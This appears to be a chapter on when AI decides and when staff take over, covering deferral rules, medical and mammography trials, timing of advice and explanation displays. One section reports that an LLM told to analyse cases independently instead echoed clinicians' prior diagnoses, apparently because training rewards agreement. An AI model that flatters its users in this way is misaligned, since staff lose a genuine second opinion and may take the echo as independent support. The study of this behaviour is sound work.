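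A deferral rule decides, case by case, whether the AI's answer stands or a person takes over. The basic version sends each case to whoever has the lower expected loss, after counting the cost of the person's time:

- expected loss if the AI decides = chance that the AI is wrong × cost of the mistake
- expected loss if staff decide = chance that staff are wrong × cost of the mistake + cost of review

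Suppose a wrong approval costs a benefits office $400, a review costs $10 in staff time, and staff get 2% of such cases wrong. The expected loss when staff decide is then $18 per case, with $8 from errors and $10 from the review. If the AI has a 3% chance of being wrong, its expected loss is $12 and it should decide. If it has a 6% chance, its expected loss is $24 and the case should go to staff. The expected losses are equal when the AI has a 4.5% chance of being wrong.

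A wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. If the office puts the cost of a wrong refusal at $2,000, the break-even point falls to 2.5%, so the same rule requires the AI to be more certain before refusing a case than before approving one. An office that counts only the money it loses itself will automate too many refusals, because the claimant bears most of the harm.

The rule needs four inputs: the AI's chance of error on this case, the staff's chance of error on the same kind of case, the harm each kind of mistake does, and the time and money review takes. Offices often have only an average error rate for staff, which can be misleading. A case that confuses the AI may confuse people too, and once the AI has taken the easy cases, staff will make mistakes more often on the rest than their old average suggests.

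Staff who take over a case may also see the AI's advice. This is a third option, alongside the AI deciding alone and staff deciding alone, and it has its own error rate. An office has to measure that rate because staff with advice may not be more accurate than the AI alone.

Computer scientists have studied such rules for years. In simple versions, a model hands over any case where its confidence is low, regardless of who will receive it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), trained a model to also consider the other decision-maker's likely errors, so that it could keep a difficult case that the person would be more likely to get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed how to train the predicting and deferring parts together. Both methods learn from past expert decisions, so an office would need records of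 what its staff decided.

The rule fails when the AI's confidence is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated chance of being right does not match how often it is right. Suppose the AI reports 97% confidence on 1,000 approvals but is right on only 90% of them. Under the rule, the AI decides them all, at an apparent cost of $12,000. The real cost is $40,000, compared with $18,000 if staff had decided them. Nobody is likely to notice the mistakes, because the staff who might have caught them never see these cases. An underconfident AI does less damage, but it sends staff many cases they didn't need to decide.

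LLMs' stated confidence can be a poor guide when people and AI disagree, which is when the rule depends on it. In the quiz tournament, using the AI's confidence to settle these disagreements did little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%, so a rule that picked the more confident answer would have chosen the wrong one.

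The players did better with a cruder rule, which was to mute the AI in advance in a part of the game where it could answer without consulting anyone. Teams muted it more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving the AI active, and that these teams gained 79% of what perfect foresight would have given them. However, 73% of mutings came later than the ideal moment.

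An office that doubts its tool's confidence scores could instead divide the work by category of case. It might let the AI handle wage income from a single employer and send all self-employment cases to staff. This rule ignores differences between cases in the same category, but the office can check it by counting past errors, without relying on the confidence scores.

### The argument for leaving physicians out

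If an AI is more accurate than physicians and their supervision makes it less accurate, the deferral rule would give it the whole task. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make that argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They think AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: eliciting relevant information, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to become better at these tasks than physicians, with or without AI.

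Part of their case is the asymmetry that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024. The medical evidence includes a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians gained little from using an LLM. GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who used it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of the article. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians did so in 37%.

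Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health (Advisory Board, 2026), and Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist. epocrates lists their commercial interests as leading an AI clinic company and investing in that company and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check closely how they selected the studies, though they do not make the studies wrong.

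More seriously, nearly all the data come from vignettes and simulated tasks. In a vignette, somebody has already talked to the patient, examined them and chosen which findings to write down. An AI working alone in a clinic has to get that information from a patient who may be frightened or confused, or may leave out something important. GPT-4's 92% is therefore good evidence about how well it reasons from a prepared case, but much weaker evidence about how well it would care for patients without a physician.

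The age of the studies mostly strengthens the argument. Emanuel and colleagues set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-4 and the other models the article relies on, so AI's lead on written cases is probably wider now than the article reports.

The claim about supervision is less well supported. In most of the experiments behind it, people reviewed every answer, and a physician who intervened only in selected cases might do less harm. Most of the experiments also counted mistakes without weighting them by severity. If a supervisor introduces errors into ten minor decisions but stops one fatal prescription, the supervised system is less accurate, but most patients would still prefer it.

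For now, the American Medical Association rejects the idea of AI working without a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" as things stand. Emanuel and colleagues predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030. Autonomous AI would also need new payment and liability rules, because the existing ones assume that a clinician is involved.

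### Microsoft's comparison of AI and physicians

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed more cases correctly than physicians did. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% on these cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

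The test is more realistic than an ordinary vignette. Each case begins with two or three sentences, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate model reveals a finding only on request. MAI-DxO uses one LLM in five roles, which include keeping a ranked list of possible diagnoses and looking for evidence against the leading one. In that earlier account, none of the patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

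The study compares MAI-DxO with individual physicians but does not test collaboration, because no physicians worked with the system. It therefore cannot show whether a physician who saw the system's diagnosis would have scored above or below 83%.

A rough calculation suggests how hard it would be for physicians working with the AI to outperform the AI alone. In 100 difficult cases, the AI misses 17. If physicians with references were right on 36% of those, they could correct about 6, and the best possible team would score 89%. In about 53 other cases, only the AI would be right. Even if the physicians kept all 6 of their own right answers, the team would outperform the AI only if they rejected its answer in fewer than 12% of those 53 cases. When only the AI was right, Küper's dermatologists rejected its answer about 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that the physicians' mistakes are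 unrelated to the AI's. It is probably generous to the physicians, since the cases the AI misses are likely to be hard for them as well.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Using real patients should answer much of the objection about vignettes, but the study as described will again measure MAI-DxO and physicians separately.

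### Sorting mammograms in the MASAI trial

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they accept that physicians and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Radiology also has the best evidence for having AI sort the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI.

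In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also gave the radiologists detection support as they read. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the AI decided only which ones got a second reader.

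Reading each of 10,000 examinations twice takes 20,000 readings. If 10% of the examinations score 10, radiologists read those 1,000 twice and the other 9,000 once, for a total of 11,000 readings, or 45% fewer.

The researchers were mainly concerned about interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. If single reading missed dangerous tumours, these cancers should have become more common.

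| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers, about 82 women compared with 93, could easily be chance. The researchers wanted to show that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, and had set the limit at a 20% higher rate. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met the limit. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and came without more false alarms. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

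This is much stronger evidence than a vignette experiment can give, because radiologists were screening real women and the researchers followed what happened to them. The results also include the effects of any over-reliance, such as harm caused by radiologists looking less carefully after a low score. But the trial tested the whole arrangement, so it cannot separate the gain from detection support from the gain from the way the AI assigned second readers. It also did not include AI working alone, so it does not establish complementarity in the strict sense. It shows that radiologists with AI can match or beat two radiologists while doing far less reading.

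The deferral rule helps explain why sorting can work here. A second reading takes about the same amount of work for every examination but prevents few missed cancers among women with low scores. Letting the AI clear some examinations alone would save more readings. If it cleared the lowest-scoring half, the 11,000 readings would fall to 6,000, but no radiologist would have a chance to find a cancer in that half. MASAI did not test this, so its results are not evidence that it would be safe.

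The SNAP review that Chohlas-Wood describes also uses a model to choose which cases get a second check. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that appeared later among women with low scores. Mistakes in benefits cases often go unnoticed unless someone looks for them, so an agency that wants the same assurance has to recheck a random sample of the cases its model ranked low.

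## Choosing when staff see the AI's answer

Staff who see the AI's answer early may anchor on it, as Dratsch's radiologists did. If they record their own answer first, they may cling to it, as Küper's dermatologists did. A workflow that reduces one of these errors can increase the other.

### Three timings, step by step

In an AI-first workflow, the AI's answer is on the screen when the physician or caseworker opens the case. They read the file with that answer in mind, check the answer as far as time allows, and decide. This protects against oversights, because the AI can suggest a rare disease that the physician would never have thought of. It is usually the quickest option, because staff decide only once. It fails when the AI is wrong and its mistake affects how staff read the rest of the file. It also leaves no record of what staff would have decided alone, so the organisation can't easily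 tell whether the advice helped.

In a staff-first workflow, staff read the case and record an answer before seeing the AI's, then keep or change their own. This protects their independent judgement, and disagreements show them which cases need a second look. However, staff must spend time entering a first answer on every case, including the many where the AI will agree. The workflow fails when staff defend a wrong first answer, or when hurried staff enter an arbitrary one just to see the AI's. The second failure is hard to detect because the records still contain a first answer for every case.

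The third option is to interrupt staff with advice only when the system detects a likely error in their answer. Staff work as usual while the AI analyses the case in the background, and the software compares the two answers. Clinicians in Kenya have used an alert tool of this kind.

This option mainly saves staff time and attention. In the earlier example, where staff are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, they disagree in 26 of 100 cases, so staff get 26 interruptions instead of 100 pieces of advice, and the AI is right in 18 of them. The other 74 cases take no extra time. But in two of those 74, both staff and the AI are wrong, and staff may take the lack of an alert as confirmation. The screen should at least show whether the check found no disagreement or never ran. In the experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, participants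 saw "No advice available" when the AI withheld its answer.

### The trial by Everett and colleagues

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the first two timings in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They gave GPT-4 long instructions to act as a diagnostic partner. The system analysed the case, set its analysis beside the physician's, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it.

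Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes. The 27 in the AI-first group pasted the vignette into the system at the start. The 43 in the staff-first group first worked alone with conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the vignette and their own answers into the system, and revised or kept those answers. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

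| | Overall score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | not reported |
| Staff-first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI-first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% to 90% | not reported |

The article gives the AI-alone figure as 87% in the results, a median of 89.5% in the discussion and 90% in the abstract. This figure comes from only 30 AI responses. Neither workflow achieved complementarity, whichever figure is used.

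Both workflows beat conventional resources by a statistically significant margin. However, there was no separate control group. The 75% is what the staff-first physicians scored before they saw the AI's answers, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case a second time rather than from the AI.

The three-point difference between the workflows was not statistically significant, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in favour of staff-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. The trial therefore can't establish that AI-first is better overall, but it makes a large advantage for staff-first unlikely under these conditions.

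AI-first physicians scored 8.9% better (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which determine what happens to a patient. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers assigned workflows to whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than to individuals, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

On those same decisions, staff-first physicians' scores rose after they saw the AI's analysis in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8% of the total. The increases added up to 102 points and the decreases to 13, on a scale of four points per case. The AI may have misled AI-first physicians just as often, but they recorded no answer before seeing its analysis, so a drop could not be detected. The 8% is therefore not evidence of a risk specific to staff-first.

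Physicians who saw the AI's answer first were 57 seconds faster per case, but the difference could be due to chance. After the researchers removed six staff-first physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. A 92-second delay would add about half an hour over 20 cases. In a SNAP office, a delay of 57 to 92 seconds would add between a fifth and a third to a five-minute income check, although the delay might be shorter if a caseworker's first answer were a single number rather than a written analysis.

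In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians gained almost nothing from an ordinary LLM on the same vignettes. Everett and colleagues credit their custom system for the improvement. This is plausible because every physician had to paste in the full case, so the benefit didn't depend on how well they worded a question. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the Everett trial, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

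### The AI anchors on the clinician

The staff-first physicians in the trial submitted the vignette and their own answers together. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the trial's less expected finding was that the transcripts suggested it was not doing so.

To check whether physicians' answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis, Everett and colleagues drew 29 staff-first and 29 AI-first encounters from two of the vignettes. In staff-first encounters, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. For AI-first encounters, they compared the AI's analysis with the initial diagnoses of staff-first physicians, which the AI had not received, and found complete overlap only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% for staff-first and 24% for AI-first encounters.

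An LLM generates its answer from all the text in its input, including any text it is told to disregard. Training may make this problem worse, because developers often train LLMs on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

The physicians' diagnoses were often reasonable, so the system was not necessarily wrong to repeat them. But a second opinion is useful mainly for what the first one missed. The system listed five possible diagnoses, so if three of them repeated the physician's, only two could be new. The physician may also take the repetition as independent support.

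This check covered two vignettes and an old model, and the researchers thought of it only after seeing the transcripts. Later work suggests that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested newer reasoning models on 61 cases, 20 times each, with no clinician input, with an expert's input and with deliberately misleading input. The input pushed the models toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who used Google's diagnostic model AMIE noticed that their follow-up questions could also lead it to conclusions the evidence did not support.

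The design rule that follows is that the AI should produce its analysis before it receives the staff member's view. This doesn't require an AI-first workflow, because the AI can finish its work long before anyone sees the result:

1. The software sends the model only the case file and saves the answer.
2. The staff member records their own answer.
3. The software shows the saved answer, unchanged.
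4. A separate request gives the model both answers and asks it to compare them.

This requires one extra request to the model. Keeping staff opinions out of the case file is harder, because a referral letter may already name a suspected disease and a benefits file may contain the caseworker's provisional finding. An organisation can test how much such opinions sway the model by adding a wrong suggestion to cases it otherwise gets right. *ROUNDS* (2026), which tests how models revise diagnoses when a clinician suggests another disease, counts the correct answers a model abandons separately from the wrong answers it corrects. Averaging the two could hide a serious problem with either one.

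### The case for committing first

If the AI biased its own second opinions, Everett's trial was not a fair test of the staff-first workflow. Its AI was also much more accurate than the physicians, so they had few AI mistakes to catch. Other experiments more strongly support having staff commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Some received AI advice along with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Those who received the advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate. They processed the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. A first answer can therefore give people something to compare the AI's reasoning with, although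 it can also make them stubborn.

The best-known older evidence comes from research on cognitive forcing, adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants immediately saw a suggestion and explanation from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

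When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing step. The share who found the right ingredient then rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% of people who had no AI. But accuracy across all questions hardly changed (56% without a forcing step and 57% with one). These averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. Forcing seems to have made people rely less on the AI in general, without making them much better at choosing when to rely on it.

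The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so a short delay or a button may work about as well as requiring a full first answer, and take less effort. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that staff will look for ways around them. The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants did an online task about meals with nothing at stake, so the results can't show what clinicians will do, but they suggest that reducing over-reliance does not necessarily improve decisions.

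For benefits decisions, the most direct evidence comes from a simulation with no human participants. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (ICML 2026) used four open-source LLMs to play officials who review an algorithm's recommendations on welfare eligibility. A mathematical model tracked their attention and trust over 16,070 decisions. In routine cases, the LLMs corrected fewer of the algorithm's errors when they saw its recommendation before making a provisional assessment, with a drop of 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points depending on the LLM.

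When the algorithm was made more accurate on routine cases, reviewers also relied on it more in unusual ones, but only if they saw its advice first. Similarly, a caseworker in a real office who sees correct recommendations all morning may go on to trust the algorithm's recommendation for an applicant with irregular gig income, where it is less accurate.

The size of the effect should not guide decisions about human staff. Everett's trial showed that an LLM readily follows an opinion it has already received, so LLM reviewers may exaggerate the harm of early advice. The study itself describes its results as evidence of the effect's direction, not as estimates of human behaviour. An agency could use them as a reason to run the same comparison with its own caseworkers.

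Patients may also prefer physicians to form an assessment before receiving AI support. Participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* expressed this preference without prompting.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested the third timing with 1,096 members of the public. Participants estimated the risk that a criminal defendant would break the terms of release before trial. A second model, trained on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, then used the case, the participant's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to predict which estimate was more accurate. The participant saw the algorithm's estimate only if the model predicted that it was more accurate.

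| | No advice | Always shown after a first answer | Shown only when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| False positives | 52.6% | 38.0% | 22.9% |
| False negatives | 36.3% | 41.8% | 51.4% |

The system showed advice on 37% of estimates, and its decision to show or withhold it was correct 74.1% of the time. Participants using it did slightly better than those who always saw advice, and they were interrupted far less often. They did worse than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80.

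The improvement came with more false negatives, which were defendants whom participants rated as low risk but who later broke their terms. In a hospital, these would be sick patients whom staff thought were well. Training a system to improve average accuracy can increase false negatives without anyone choosing that result, so designers should give more weight to missed illnesses and wrongful refusals when they train it.

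Participants accepted the advice 73.5% of the time when it appeared only on selected cases and 30.5% when it appeared on every case. The choice of cases explains little of that difference, because another group saw advice on a random selection of cases and still accepted it 68.3% of the time. People seem to take advice more seriously when they see it less often. That helps if the advice is usually right, but it may also make them more likely to accept advice that is wrong.

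The method also needs past cases with both the staff's own answer and the true outcome. Hospitals can collect these for many diagnoses. Benefits offices seldom learn the true outcome, so they would do better to start with simple triggers for showing the AI's answer, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub.

### A rule for choosing

The choice should depend first on whether staff or the AI is more often right when they disagree. Suppose staff end up with the AI's answer in 70% of these cases if they see it first, and in 40% if they have already committed to their own. In the example with 26 disagreements, where the AI is right in 18, AI-first produces a net gain of about 7 correct answers and staff-first about 4. If the AI were right in only 8 of the 26, AI-first would lose about 7 and staff-first about 4. Showing the AI's answer first therefore increases both the gain when the AI is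 more accurate than staff and the loss when it is less accurate. This calculation assumes that committing first doesn't help staff recognise bad advice. If it does, staff-first will do better than these figures suggest.

The best time to show the AI's answer also depends on how difficult the case is. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer helped on cases of medium difficulty but could reduce accuracy on difficult ones, where the physicians resisted an AI that contradicted them. Seeing the answer during the diagnosis reduced that resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases.

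Lack of time makes both orders worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, the weight of the AI's advice in people's final estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight of their own independent estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Hurried staff are therefore more likely to follow a wrong AI answer they see early, but they also have the least time to work out a careful answer of their own first.

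| Situation | Timing |
|---|---|
| Routine cases that staff usually get right, or little time per case | Advice only when the system detects a likely error |
| Moderately difficult cases, staff and AI about equally accurate, time for a first answer | Staff-first |
| Difficult cases on which local tests show the AI is clearly more accurate | AI-first, with time to check |
| Cases on which the AI is less accurate than staff | Staff-first, or no AI |

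Nobody can label each case as easy or difficult in advance, so an organisation has to apply the rule to whole categories of case. An urgent warning about a deteriorating patient should appear immediately, whatever the category. If an organisation doesn't yet know whether staff or the AI is usually right when they disagree, it should start with the staff-first workflow if there is time, because that workflow records both answers, which provides the data needed to choose.

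## Choosing what the AI shows with its answer

In every workflow that uses AI, staff see the AI's answer at some point, and the organisation has to decide what to show beside it. Developers often add an explanation, a confidence figure or a source so that staff can judge whether the answer is right. This works only if the addition looks different when the answer is wrong and staff notice the difference. Several common additions look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

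### The bare answer

A bare answer, such as "pneumonia" or "the gift counts as income", takes a second to read, but staff can judge it only against the file and what they already know. That may be enough for a physician who has a diagnosis in mind, but it doesn't help an unsure reader decide whether to accept the answer, which probably contributed to under-reliance in Gaube's study.

The wording of even a short answer can affect how staff respond. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. One found that people agreed with the AI more often when it told them what to do than when it neutrally described a finding. A hospital that has doubts about its tool could therefore have it display "signs of pneumonia in the left lung" rather than "treat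 for pneumonia".

### Written explanations

An LLM can explain an answer in ordinary language by naming the signs that support it. The explanation is meant to help staff notice a false statement or a weak step in the argument, even when the text is fluent.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested several ways of displaying an AI's answers about skin images. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The plainest showed the AI's answer with a confidence figure, so no group saw the answer alone.

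| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence figure | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The displays that raised people's accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. People who read an LLM explanation seem simply to have followed the AI more. Their average accuracy rose by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the plainest display, but only because the AI was right five times out of six. At the rates in the table, the LLM explanation would lead to lower accuracy than the plainest display if the AI were right on fewer than about 58% of images.

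This is partly because of how the researchers produced the explanations. An image model chose the answer, and GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images, then wrote a justification for it, whether or not the answer was right. In one case, the image model classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson had no obvious reason to object. The LLM seldom invented signs, but it often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay users found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

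In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each image, a much harder task. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the plainest display, the AI's answer with its confidence figure, raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the LLM explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between the two could easily be chance (p = 0.268), so there is no good evidence that explanations made physicians more or less accurate than the plainest display did.

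The LLM explanations did help physicians know when they were likely to be right. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the explanations. The explanations improved the match between confidence and accuracy even when the AI was wrong, while the other displays made it worse in those cases. This could matter in a clinic, where a physician who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient or order a biopsy.

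Xu and colleagues also conclude from the small change in physicians' accuracy that they resisted wrong advice. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because physicians who are right about one image in nine have little accuracy to lose, and one who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more persuasive, since the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

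When physicians saw the LLM explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only on images where the AI was also right rose by 19 percentage points. This figure is rough because the study had only about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order, but it is a reason to be careful about combining LLM explanations with an AI-first workflow.

How an AI explains its answer can matter as much as whether it explains it at all. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points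 more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer. The list did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It was not statistically significant when they compared only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this comparison left out the cases where advice made the most difference.

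### Heat maps and similar cases

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. If the colour falls on something irrelevant to the disease, a clinician should become suspicious.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when it gave no explanation, and by 4.4 points when it included image explanations.

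The researchers also gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, which cut accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. This difference could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians apparently did not use this information to detect the bias.

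One likely reason is that a heat map shows where the model found its evidence without identifying a finding that a clinician can check. A coloured patch over a lung looks reasonable whether or not there is disease beneath it. The annotations that helped Gaube's participants marked the suspected bleed, so they could look there and decide whether blood was present.

Showing similar past cases has a similar weakness if the software picks only cases that support its answer. In Xu's study, the similar images all had the same diagnosis the AI had given. A person told that a mole was melanoma saw only other melanomas, and could not see whether the mole looked more like a harmless one. A designer could instead show the closest cases regardless of diagnosis, or the closest cases for each of the two most likely diagnoses.

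An older experiment gives some support for showing evidence on both sides. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Some workers saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. Others also saw highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. These workers agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

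The same experiment is among the best evidence that an explanation can add nothing to a good confidence figure. Workers judging beer reviews were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, an example of complementarity. When the AI also highlighted words to explain its answer, they were 88% accurate. Results were similar for book reviews and law school admission test questions, and explanations written by a person did no better. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer also made people less accurate when the answer was wrong.

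### When explanations help

A review of 45 studies by Jackson and colleagues included 13 that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, while in two others clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained a wrong answer. The review's search ended in May 2025, so it does not cover the later experiments by Xu and Spitzer. Only three of the 45 studies used LLMs and only two took place in real clinics, so its findings apply more to image tools in experiments than to chatbots on wards.

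*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that people can use it to verify the answer, which could account for these mixed results. Xu's lay participants could see that a mole was asymmetrical but not tell whether the asymmetry meant cancer. Specialists can check more of an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% accurate when it came with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. The gain was statistically significant but uneven, since 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

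Checking also has to be worth the effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research in which changing the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation could reduce over-reliance. A caseworker has little reason to check a paragraph of reasoning if that takes four minutes and working out the answer from the file takes five. A reference such as "Pay stub, page 2, gross pay $1,840" takes a few seconds to check.

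### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is the quickest signal to read and is meant to show staff which answers need checking. It works only if the model is well calibrated, and models often aren't at first. The model Bansal and colleagues used for reviews had poorly calibrated confidence scores, so they corrected the scores using a separate set of cases before showing them to anyone.

Suppose a tool labels 100 answers "90% confident" and 75 of them are right. Staff who trust the label expect 10 mistakes, but there are 25. If staff are right 80% of the time on their own, they will reasonably defer to a tool that seems to be right 90% of the time, and because the label is wrong, they will get 75 answers right instead of 80.

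The label also distorts decisions about what to check. If checking an answer takes five minutes and reveals any mistake in it, checking all 100 answers takes 500 minutes. Staff who expect 10 mistakes will think each one takes 50 minutes to find, and may decide that checking isn't worthwhile. There are actually 25 mistakes, so each one takes 20 minutes to find.

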